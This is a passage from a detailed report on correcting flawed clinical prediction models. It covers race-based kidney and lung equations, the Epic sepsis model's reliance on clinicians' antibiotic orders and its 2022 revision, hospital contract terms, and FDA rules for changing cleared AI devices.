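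In December 2022, the network's board voted unanimously to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whose starting date depended on a race-based estimate. Each transplant program had to find these candidates on its list, use old laboratory results to work out when they would have qualified without that estimate, and apply for the missing time. It also had to notify its candidates and confirm by 3 January 2024 that it had done all this (OPTN, 2024).

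HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports on a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, which found that 21,119 candidates had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time by June 2025. When the policy began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. The study compared rates before and after the change, so something else could have contributed. But the rate for other candidates did not change significantly at that point, which makes a general rise in transplants a less likely explanation. It also suggests that the correction did little harm to other patients, although they were competing for the same kidneys.

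Receiving extra time did not guarantee a kidney. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the candidates who gained time had a transplant during the study, and that white patients still had the highest transplant rate. Fewer than one in three Black candidates gained any time. Some of the others had learned of their disease only when their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test to correct. Khazanchi also suspected that some hospitals had fewer resources to search for old records.

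*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found 274 Black patients at one transplant center who were eligible for a correction. Only 109 received one, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory documents and another nine had died.

### Drug doses, trials and lost diagnoses

A lower eGFR can bring a patient earlier care, but it can also rule out a treatment. According to Mohottige and colleagues, supporters of the race coefficient worried that without it Black patients might receive too little chemotherapy, miss the cutoff for clinical trials or lose access to metformin, a common diabetes drug. US labeling rules out metformin below an eGFR of 30. For a 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 2.5, switching to the new equation lowers the estimate from 31.2 to 28.7. This protects him from a drug he should not take if his true GFR is 28, but denies him one he could have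 had if it is 32. *Development and validation of a race-agnostic computable phenotype for kidney health* adds that a lower estimate could stop someone from donating a kidney or having some kinds of scan.

Supporters inferred these harms from treatment cutoffs, whereas Khazanchi and colleagues counted actual transplants. There is particular uncertainty about cancer drugs because the studies used to develop the equations typically left out patients with cancer, according to *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*. For dosing and transplant listing, *eGFR Equations for Adults*, from the US government's kidney institute (NIDDK), leaves care teams to account for the remaining bias in each patient's case.

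For patients who are not Black, the new equation raises the estimate. A white man of 60 with a creatinine of 3.3 goes from 19.2 to 20.6 and no longer qualifies for waiting time. CKD-EPI projected that the change would add about 600,000 Black adults in the United States to those counted as having chronic kidney disease and remove about 3 million adults of other races. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, puts the number removed at 5.51 million. He argues for keeping race on the grounds that the original equation led to the same treatment advice for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR. The test on 4,050 people partly supports him, since the gap between groups was smaller under the old equation. But that equation still overestimated kidney function in Black participants, an error that delays transplants.

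### Lung function equations

The kidney decision covered one formula. As of March 2025, 42 risk calculators and five laboratory tests still used race or ethnicity, according to The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025), and many physicians and hospital systems were resisting change.

One widely used example is spirometry, which measures how much air a person can blow out and compares it with the amount expected for someone similar. Race-based equations expect less from Black patients. A hypothetical Black man who blows out 3.0 liters scores 75% against an expected 4.0 liters. If the software lowers the expected amount to 3.4 liters because he is Black, he scores 88% and his lungs look healthier. The Markup notes that this adjustment makes it harder for Black patients to reach a transplant list. A single reference for everyone falls between the old ones, so more Black patients and fewer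 white patients count as impaired, much as with the kidney refit.

Professional bodies have also led this change. According to the NYC Health Department, a New York City coalition of health systems pressed the American Thoracic Society, the lung specialists' association, to update its recommendations. Hospitals have been slower to act. The Digital Medicine Society's *De-implementing racial bias in healthcare* reports that five of the eight institutions that chose to work on lung tests were still planning in 2024.

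In Philadelphia, a health insurance executive organised twelve health systems to drop race from four tools, including the kidney and lung equations. The kidney change moved 721 patients onto or up the transplant list, according to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*. The effects of the lung change are harder to count, because a spirometry result affects many decisions about diagnosis, surgery and disability.

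### What carries over to deep models

Race was a visible term in a published formula, so a first-year medical student could find it and object. A token detector inside an X-ray network is much harder to find, and harder to remove. Once race was removed, the kidney equation used only creatinine, age and sex. An image network that no longer receives the patient's race may still infer it, as the Google team's model did from chest X-rays.

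The refit was also public, and no single vendor controlled it. Beth Israel could change its own reports in 2017 without asking anyone. A hospital that receives only scores from a commercial model cannot remove a coefficient. One advantage of central control is that a developer can give every hospital the same corrected model, avoiding years in which a patient's estimate depends on where he has his blood test.

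Some lessons apply to deep models. Refitting the equation without race distributed the error differently than deleting the race coefficient did, so a developer should compare both corrections before choosing one. Hospitals also need to keep the original inputs, scores and model versions. Without these records, they may be unable to identify the patients a faulty feature harmed, just as transplant programs could not correct waiting times without old blood test results.

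The transplant network's method may be the most useful precedent for closed commercial models. The network refused to accept race-based estimates for the transplant waiting list, which it controlled, without editing any laboratory's software. An insurer or a transplant network could likewise refuse scores from an uncorrected X-ray model without access to the model's internals, provided that each score came with a record of the version that produced it.

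## What a hospital can change, and the case of the Epic sepsis model

A hospital that buys a prediction model from a vendor usually cannot edit it, unlike a laboratory that runs the kidney equation. The best-documented case is a model from Epic Systems. Epic's records software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the company's chief executive, cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model estimates the risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that makes organs fail and contributes to about a third of US hospital deaths. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and a high enough score triggers an alert.

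The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, so part of the score reflected doctors' suspicion of infection. Hospital researchers exposed the weakness, but they depended on Epic to correct the model. Epic released a new version in 2022, and each health system then had to decide whether to install it.

### How clinicians' suspicion got into the model

Version 1 was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Epic developed it with data from three health systems. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the model's inputs as demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures.

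In an invented example, a patient's vital signs and blood results give a predicted risk of 4%, and an antibiotic order adds 0.6 to the log odds. The order alone raises the predicted risk to 7%. At a hospital that sends alerts at a score of 6, the alert arrives just after the doctor has prescribed the treatment.

Clinicians' suspicion of sepsis also influenced the model through its labels. Epic identified past sepsis cases from billing codes and set the start of each case at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, a researcher at the University of Michigan, explained in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model had learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, although clinicians miss some cases. Vetoing only the antibiotic inputs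 would therefore have left part of the problem, because the model would still have been trained on those labels.

Bennett, Russell and colleagues compared Epic's model with the warning score that five Colorado hospitals already used. Across 8,206 hospitalizations in 2017, Epic's model was more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.62. But it typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after staff had drawn blood for a first lactate test, which doctors often order because they suspect sepsis. The model did not run in the emergency departments, which may explain some of the delay. One of the researchers worked at Epic, so the company had access to this result two years before the criticism from Michigan.

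### Testing the scores from before treatment

Wong, Otles et al. (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 of the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics.

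That study compared scores with when patients met the criteria for sepsis, but doctors often act earlier. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore also looked for the first sign that a clinician had recognised the problem: an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, one of these came before the patient met the criteria. They calculated the model's performance with three cutoffs, using 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis.

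| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUROC is slightly worse than guessing. The positive predictive value in that row is about the same as the overall rate of sepsis, so an alert issued before treatment gave doctors almost no information about which patients were in danger.

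Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurred because the record contains less information early in a hospital stay. The median number of clinical orders was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when patients met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out everything clinicians had ordered. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The extra 0.06 roughly indicates how much Epic's model depended on clinicians' behavior, though the two models also differed in other ways.

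The researchers never removed the antibiotic input and reran the model, and they offer its effect as a hypothesis. Performance fell further when they excluded scores from after the blood culture order (0.53) than when they excluded scores from after the fluids order (0.61). There is strong evidence that version 1 gave little early warning at Michigan, but only weak evidence of how much of that came from one input.

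Some developers use treatment data on purpose. The team behind Sepsis Watch, a model built at Duke University, included antibiotic administration and lactate tests among its inputs because they improved performance. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) add in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that earlier work recommends this for models intended for clinical use. Sepsis Watch was also meant to help staff confirm the diagnosis and complete a required bundle of sepsis treatments. Knowing that a patient has already had antibiotics helps with those tasks, but not with a first warning. A better AUROC doesn't by itself justify including treatment data, because scores calculated after treatment can raise it without helping anyone.

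### What Michigan could adjust

Michigan's hospital operations committee set the alarm threshold at 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed this choice after the 2021 study and argued that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts without changing the AUROC.

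When a model ranks patients no better than chance, changing the alert threshold can't make its alerts more accurate, because patients with and without sepsis are equally likely to reach any given score. If 5% of patients have sepsis, about 5% of alerts will be correct whether the threshold is 5, 8 or 50. Raising the threshold gives staff fewer false alarms but misses more patients with sepsis. For scores from before treatment, the committee could only choose how to balance the two.

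Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts for a patient, usually for some hours after the first. This reduces the workload but can hide an alert that correctly warns of sepsis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) simulated an eight-hour silence with version 2 at three Massachusetts hospitals. AUROC, calculated across hourly predictions throughout the stay, fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They say this is because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, and the silence then covers the hours just before they fall ill.

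Michigan could switch the alerts off, and did so in April 2020. According to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*, other hospitals also switched off version 1's alerts, and doctors at some hospitals that kept the alerts learned to ignore them.

Version 1 used fixed coefficients, so a hospital could not retrain it on its own patients. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) reports that Epic responded to the 2021 study by saying that hospitals had to analyse and tune the model before using it, and that administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), written by two of the company's clinicians, adds that Epic supplied a validation tool for each health system to measure the model's accuracy, and that clinicians could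 hover over a score to see what had gone into it. None of these measures changed the antibiotic input.

If so, hospitals could see that the model used antibiotics and could measure the result, but they could not change the formula inside Epic's software. A hospital with programmers could in principle have built its own copy without antibiotics as an input. As with the kidney equation, it would have needed to refit the other weights after removing that one. The hospital might also have become a manufacturer under US device law.

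### What Epic changed

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. STAT obtained corporate documents, described in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, which show that the company now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before using it on patients. They also show that Epic changed its definition of sepsis and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. Epic also changed the type of model.

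| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Logistic regression | Gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees whose results add up |
| What it learned to predict | Sepsis in billing codes, starting when a clinician intervened | Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on organ failure and suspected infection |
| Fit to the hospital | Same coefficients everywhere | Hospitals can train it on their own past patients |
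| Antibiotics | Used as a predictor | Less reliance on antibiotic orders |

Training a model locally gives a hospital more influence than setting a threshold does, but the developer still makes the main decisions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Epic and Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston, divided the work. Epic chose the model's structure, its inputs and the settings that control training. Mass General Brigham matched each input to the right field in its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 past encounters.

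This kind of training adjusts the weight of each input according to how well it predicts sepsis in local records. If antibiotic orders predict sepsis there, the model will keep using them. The matching step might offer a way around this, because version 2 can work with missing values. A hospital that supplied no medication data during training would in theory get a model that had not learned to use any. Dutta and colleagues do not report trying this, and a hospital would need to know whether Epic permits it.

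### Whether version 2 still uses antibiotics

Version 2 still uses medication data. Dutta and colleagues list "medication administration" among its inputs, alongside age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments and procedures. They do not say which drugs count, and Epic gives the full details only to customers. STAT reported only that Epic was reducing its reliance on antibiotic orders, not that it was removing them. A record that a nurse gave a drug is also separate from the doctor's order for it, so a model could stop using one and keep the other.

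Tests of its timing are more reassuring. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, of which 7,401 (3.3%) involved sepsis. They first counted all scores up to the time a patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, then only scores from before the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The table gives the positive predictive value at the threshold that catches 60% of cases.

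| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians acted | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 0.13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 0.26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 0.25 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.20 |

The losses of 0.01 to 0.03 are far smaller than the 0.15 that Kamran and colleagues found for version 1. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found no loss under the Sepsis-3 definition when they excluded scores that came after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. Excluding scores that came after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. This may be partly because the remaining patients were more alike, since another measure, which depends on how common sepsis is, improved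 at the same time.

These results show that version 2 can rank patients usefully before doctors act, but the antibiotic record could still affect its scores afterwards. A direct test would add or remove only that record and measure how much the score changes.

The new definition of sepsis still depends on what clinicians do. In the four-system study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out anyone whose sepsis nobody treated. An early warning could help those patients most, but a model trained on such labels learns in part to predict whom doctors will treat, even if no antibiotic appears among its inputs.

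### Why the improvement has no single cause

The four health systems ran version 1 silently after switching to version 2, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two on the same patients. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 0.07 to 0.14. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. This is much stronger evidence of improvement than a comparison with the 2021 study, which used a different definition of sepsis.

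The comparison still favored version 2, because the researchers judged both models by Sepsis-3, which version 2 had learned to predict and version 1 had not. Version 2 was also producing live alerts, which may also have distorted the results. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help classify the patient as a sepsis case. This effect was probably small, because the rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four sites. It could not have occurred at Mass General Brigham, where staff never saw the scores, and the AUROC there was similar, at 0.89.

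Epic changed the type of model, the labels, the fit to each hospital and the use of antibiotics at the same time. All four sites trained the model locally before using it, so Wong and colleagues could not say how it would have performed without local training. Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without local training on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, and found an AUROC of 0.86 when they gave each patient a single score. That is within the range of the locally trained sites, which suggests that local training may not explain most of the gain. But the patients were different, and Tuttle and colleagues argue that their single-score method inflates the result.

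To measure the effect of antibiotics alone, someone would have to train version 2 twice on the same patients, once with medication data and once without. Epic could do this, or a hospital could with Epic's cooperation. Until then, no one can tell from the improvement how much a veto on antibiotics would have achieved by itself.

Version 2 also produced many false alarms. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases over a whole encounter, staff at the four systems would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The study excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because the patient became septic in the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores that early without a blood count.

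### A correction that hospitals could decline

Unlike a feature veto, Epic's correction did not bind every hospital that runs the model. According to figures Epic gave Dutta and colleagues, 125 health care organizations were running version 1 and 78 were running version 2 in May 2025, two and a half years after the release. Wong and colleagues report that by August, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals had version 2, and more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

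Neither study explains the delay. A small hospital may lack the staff time and the large set of past records that local training requires. That lack would not be a good reason to stay with version 1 if version 2 without local training performs elsewhere as it did at Tufts, though a hospital would have to check this on its own patients. Replacing a live model also carries some risk. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

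The old results therefore remain relevant. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that a review by Northwell Health researchers pooled outside tests of Epic's models and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for sepsis. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. That is a fair defense of version 2, but it doesn't help patients at the organizations that still run version 1. A hospital that turns down a better version may also face questions about liability.

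### What a hospital committee can do

The studies that put pressure on Epic came from hospitals that used its model. Singh, who worked on the 2021 validation, also chaired a committee that Michigan's health system created to oversee machine learning, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. His work there made him curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their AI tools worked, and it gave him a reason to ask whether Epic's model was any good.

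Other hospitals could repeat the most revealing test without access to the model's code. Kamran and colleagues needed the stored scores, the times of clinicians' orders and a record of who developed sepsis, which hospitals already hold. An analyst would calculate the AUROC from all scores recorded before patients met the sepsis criteria, then from those recorded before the first order, and compare the drop with that of a simple model built from vital signs. If the AUROC of the vendor's model drops much more, the committee has good grounds to ask the vendor which inputs reflect clinicians' decisions.

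The choice of statistic can mislead a committee. At Tufts, the AUROC was 0.86 with one score per patient but 0.62 when Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. With the same change, false alerts per correct alert rose from 6 to 24. The per-patient figures suggest a useful product, but the per-prediction figures are closer to what a nurse experiences on a shift.

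A committee's results also apply mainly to its own hospital. The threshold that detected 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so using Emory's threshold at Michigan would have missed many patients. Wong and colleagues report that many health systems still install sepsis models without validating them. A committee without analysts can set a threshold and switch a model off, but it will have little evidence for either decision.

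### The federal duty to look for discriminatory inputs

US civil rights law requires hospitals to examine some model inputs. The Department of Health and Human Services issued 45 CFR 92.210 in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act, and the rule applies to health providers that receive federal funds. These providers must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. They had to comply with both duties by 1 May 2025.

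Antibiotics are not on that list, so the rule would not have required anyone to question the most suspect input in version 1. The rule does cover version 2, because it uses the patient's age. Results at Tufts show the kind of age differences a hospital might look for. With the threshold at 25, version 2 caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. The 35% figure is imprecise because the younger group had only 54 cases. Among patients without sepsis, version 2 raised a false alarm for 32% of the older group and fewer than 1% of the younger one.

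A difference like this does not prove discrimination. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, so a model that uses age will naturally give older patients higher scores. Wong and colleagues found that differences in accuracy between groups mostly followed how common sepsis was in each. A hospital could still decide that missing two-thirds of the cases in young adults is unacceptable and lower the threshold for that group, though this would cause more false alarms.

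The rule binds the hospital but gives it no power over the vendor. In a dispute over a feature, the rule is useful because the hospital can tell the vendor it needs a list of inputs to comply. The rule does not require the hospital to remove an input or the vendor to offer a version without it.

### Disclosure rules and contracts

As of early December 2026, a federal rule still requires vendors of certified records software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool, but the rule ends on 28 December. Hospitals will then depend on their contracts for this information, even though they are expected under the civil rights rule to know which sensitive inputs their tools use.

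The sepsis model shows the limits of disclosure. According to Epic, its customers could already see the model's inputs and formula in 2021. Hundreds of hospitals ran the model anyway, and the correction came after outside researchers published its results. Hospitals can learn from a list of inputs that a model uses antibiotics, but someone still has to measure whether that makes its alerts late.

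A contract can go further than the federal rule did, because it can oblige a vendor to act. The history of the sepsis model suggests several terms worth asking for:

- **Inputs.** A full list, including which drugs count as medication data and whether the model uses orders, administrations or both, with notice before any change.
- **Testing.** The right to run a new version silently beside the old one, and to publish the results.
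- **Records.** Storage of every score with its time and model version, so that the hospital can check performance before treatment.
- **Response.** A deadline by which the vendor must investigate a suspect feature that the hospital reports, and either correct it or explain in writing why it should stay.
- **Exit.** The right to switch the model off without losing the rest of the records system or paying a penalty.

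The response clause comes closest to a veto, though it still leaves the decision with the vendor. A stronger version would require the vendor to supply a model without the disputed input. The vendor might reasonably object that it would have to build and test a different model for each customer.

Whether a hospital can win such terms depends on its bargaining power. Epic held 42% of the US market for acute care hospitals in 2024, according to TechTarget. Replacing a whole records system over one model would be disproportionate, but a hospital could more credibly threaten to replace the model alone, now that startups are testing rival sepsis models. Health systems could also negotiate as a group. The four that took part in the 2026 validation pooled their results without sharing patient data, and a larger group could use the same arrangement to bring a vendor evidence about a feature from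 many hospitals.

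## United States rules on changing a model after clearance

A vendor that agrees to remove a spurious feature may still need the FDA's permission before hospitals can use the corrected model. This depends on whether the law treats the model as a medical device and, if so, on how much the correction changes it and whether the FDA has already authorised that kind of change. Most of the detail comes from FDA guidance, which explains how the agency reads the law but is not itself binding.

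### Which models the FDA regulates

Software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is normally a device. In 2016, Congress made an exception for some decision-support software. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's copy of the guidance that the FDA reissued on 29 January 2026, lists four criteria that software must meet to fall outside device law:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
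2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional without directing the decision.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

A model that reads X-rays fails the first criterion, so it is a device no matter how well it explains its scores. Sepsis alerts are devices for other reasons. FDA staff said at a town hall in March that software is a device if it detects sepsis from a patient's medical information and sends an alert (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, transcript, 2026). Such an alert gives a specific diagnosis, and the clinician has too little time to review the basis for it.

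That description closely fits the Epic sepsis model, although the staff named no product. The FDA has not necessarily reviewed every model that meets the definition. In 2022, neither Epic's nor Cerner's sepsis tool had FDA clearance, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke*. A developer whose software shows a risk score without an alarm also has some grounds to argue that it is not a device, because the FDA staff said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device and that some predictions of harm within 24 hours may still meet the fourth criterion.

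The January 2026 revision relaxed the FDA's approach. Software that gives one answer instead of several options still fails the third criterion. But if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements. This policy can cover software that gives a single risk score. One FDA example is a program that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it.

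Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the 2022 version of the guidance imposed conditions that were not in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). A day later, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

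The table applies the criteria to kinds of model discussed earlier. The last two rows are inferences from the guidance and could differ depending on how a particular product works.

| Model | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector for X-rays | Device | Analyses a medical image |
| Melanoma app for patients | Device | Analyses a medical image and advises patients |
| Sepsis alarm | Device | Gives a specific, urgent warning |
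| Kidney function equation | Probably outside, or not enforced | Uses a routine test result, age and sex in a published formula |
| Risk of death from discharge notes | Unclear | Uses medical records, but clinicians may be unable to review the basis |

The fourth criterion only partly keeps models with hidden features under FDA review. The guidance recommends that developers describe the inputs, the general method, the development data and the validation results in plain language. A developer could do all of that for a model that reads discharge notes, and accurately list the notes as the input, without discovering that the model relies on one hospital's template.

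If a model falls outside device law, its developer can remove a feature without asking the FDA, and so can a hospital with access to the model. The drawback is that the FDA checks neither the faulty version nor the corrected one.

### When the manufacturer decides that no submission is needed

Suppose the FDA has cleared a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. The manufacturer filed a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), and the FDA agreed that the model was substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. The manufacturer then discovers that the model relies on one hospital's metal token and retrains the network with a penalty for that reliance.

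The manufacturer first decides for itself whether a change needs a new FDA submission. Under the regulation quoted in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), it needs a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in intended use. If it concludes that neither applies, it can document its reasons and release the update. High-risk devices that went through premarket approval, a more demanding review, generally need a supplementary application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is not significant.

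The manufacturer might argue that removing the token only restores the performance it promised. RAPS's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on 510(k) Device Modifications* describes the FDA's 2016 draft guidance on software changes. Under that draft, a change made only to return a device to the specifications of its most recently cleared version would most likely not need a new 510(k). This would help the manufacturer if, for example, the cleared version blanked out the corners of each image and a later update accidentally turned that step off.

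That argument is weaker for the token, because the cleared version already relied on it. The correction is meant to change patients' scores, and the draft said that a new 510(k) was likely if a change affected a device's clinical functioning. The FDA finalised the advice as *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) summarises it as saying that substantial changes to an algorithm are likely to need a new 510(k). Manufacturers must also consider the combined effect of several changes, so the company could not avoid a submission by reducing the model's reliance on the token in ten small steps.

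A manufacturer that decides not to file a submission still has to follow its quality system, the internal procedures it uses to design, check and record its products. New rules for these systems, which adopt the international standard ISO 13485, took effect on 2 February 2026. The FDA describes the requirements as substantially similar to the old ones, so the change does not give hospitals or clinicians a new role in the decision. They may not know that anyone considered the token unless the manufacturer tells them.

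A company that gets this decision wrong risks enforcement. In May 2023, the FDA sent a warning letter to iRhythm, the maker of a wearable heart monitor called the Zio AT. The agency had cleared the monitor for patients who did not need real-time monitoring, and objected that iRhythm was promoting it for high-risk patients. The letter illustrates the rule on intended use, though the case did not involve a spurious feature. The manufacturer of the pneumonia model could break the same rule by advertising the corrected version for a new purpose, such as screening people without symptoms.

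### A new submission

A new 510(k) is usually the safer choice for a retrained network whose scores have changed. The manufacturer describes the correction, tests the new version and waits for the FDA's decision before releasing it. The manufacturer can also seek permission for later corrections by including a plan for them in the same submission.

This review can expose problems that the manufacturer's own tests missed. The FDA advises that test data be independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites. A model that had switched from relying on the token to relying on some other mark at the training hospitals would probably do worse at those sites. But testing at outside sites would not expose reliance on chest drains, because hospitals everywhere use them. A separate guidance on managing AI devices over their life cycle and on what to include in a submission was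 still a draft in July 2025 (Nichols, 2025, *FDA Guidances on AI-Enabled Devices*).

The corrected model may also score lower than the original on the same test if the original clearance relied on an AUROC inflated by pooling data from several hospitals, as in Zech and colleagues' study. The manufacturer would then need to show results for each hospital separately and explain why the old figure was too high.

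Hospitals may keep using the faulty version while they wait for the review, but skipping it could be worse, because corrections can make previously correct predictions wrong. Meanwhile, the manufacturer can warn hospitals about the token, and a hospital can switch the model off if the warning is serious enough.

### A plan authorised in advance

A manufacturer can avoid this delay with a predetermined change control plan. It describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the manufacturer later makes one of those changes and follows the plan, it does not need a new submission. Congress added these plans to device law in December 2022.

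FDA issued the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The more detailed advice and examples below come from the December 2024 version, in which FDA asks for the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August version also covers when a change still needs a new submission.

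The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects. For the pneumonia model, it might describe retraining to reduce reliance on text, side markers and tokens outside the patient's body. The manufacturer also has to state whether software or people will make each change, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

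The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

- Data management: where new X-rays will come from, who will label them, and how the company will keep test images out of training.
- Retraining: what will trigger it, and which parts of the model may change. In this case, the trigger could be a difference in scores between the same X-rays with and without the token.
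- Performance evaluation: the measurements, the statistical tests and the results the new version must achieve. The manufacturer compares it with both the original version and the latest one.
- Updates: how hospitals will receive the new version, what the company will tell them, and how it will monitor the results.

If the new version fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the tests only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

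The third part is the impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. For the token, the manufacturer should consider whether the retrained model might miss more pneumonia in some patients or start relying on another mark. It must also explain how the tests in the protocol would detect such harm.

The guidance names three kinds of change that may suit a plan. The first is better performance after retraining on new data of the same type, from the patient population the device already serves. The second is a change to inputs, such as accepting images from a new scanner or transforming the image before the model processes it. The third is a limited change in use, such as a claim about a subgroup of the patients for whom the FDA authorised the device. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. *Small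 Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the kinds of change the FDA considers suitable hardly differ between the draft guidance and the final text of December 2024.

Blanking out the corners of an X-ray could count as transforming an input, and retraining without the token could count as improving performance, though neither is among the FDA's examples. The agency encourages manufacturers to discuss a proposed plan with its reviewers before submitting it, so a company could find out whether the reviewers would accept this approach.

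If the pneumonia model has no plan, its manufacturer can't write one after finding the token and use it straight away, because the FDA must first authorise it through a marketing submission. A plan therefore helps only manufacturers that prepared for such a correction before they needed it.

Before buying a model, hospitals can check whether it has a plan. The FDA names the plan in the device's authorisation letter and recommends that the labeling mention it and that public summaries describe the planned changes and tests. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) reports that use of such plans is also growing quickly in other countries, though European and British rules differ.

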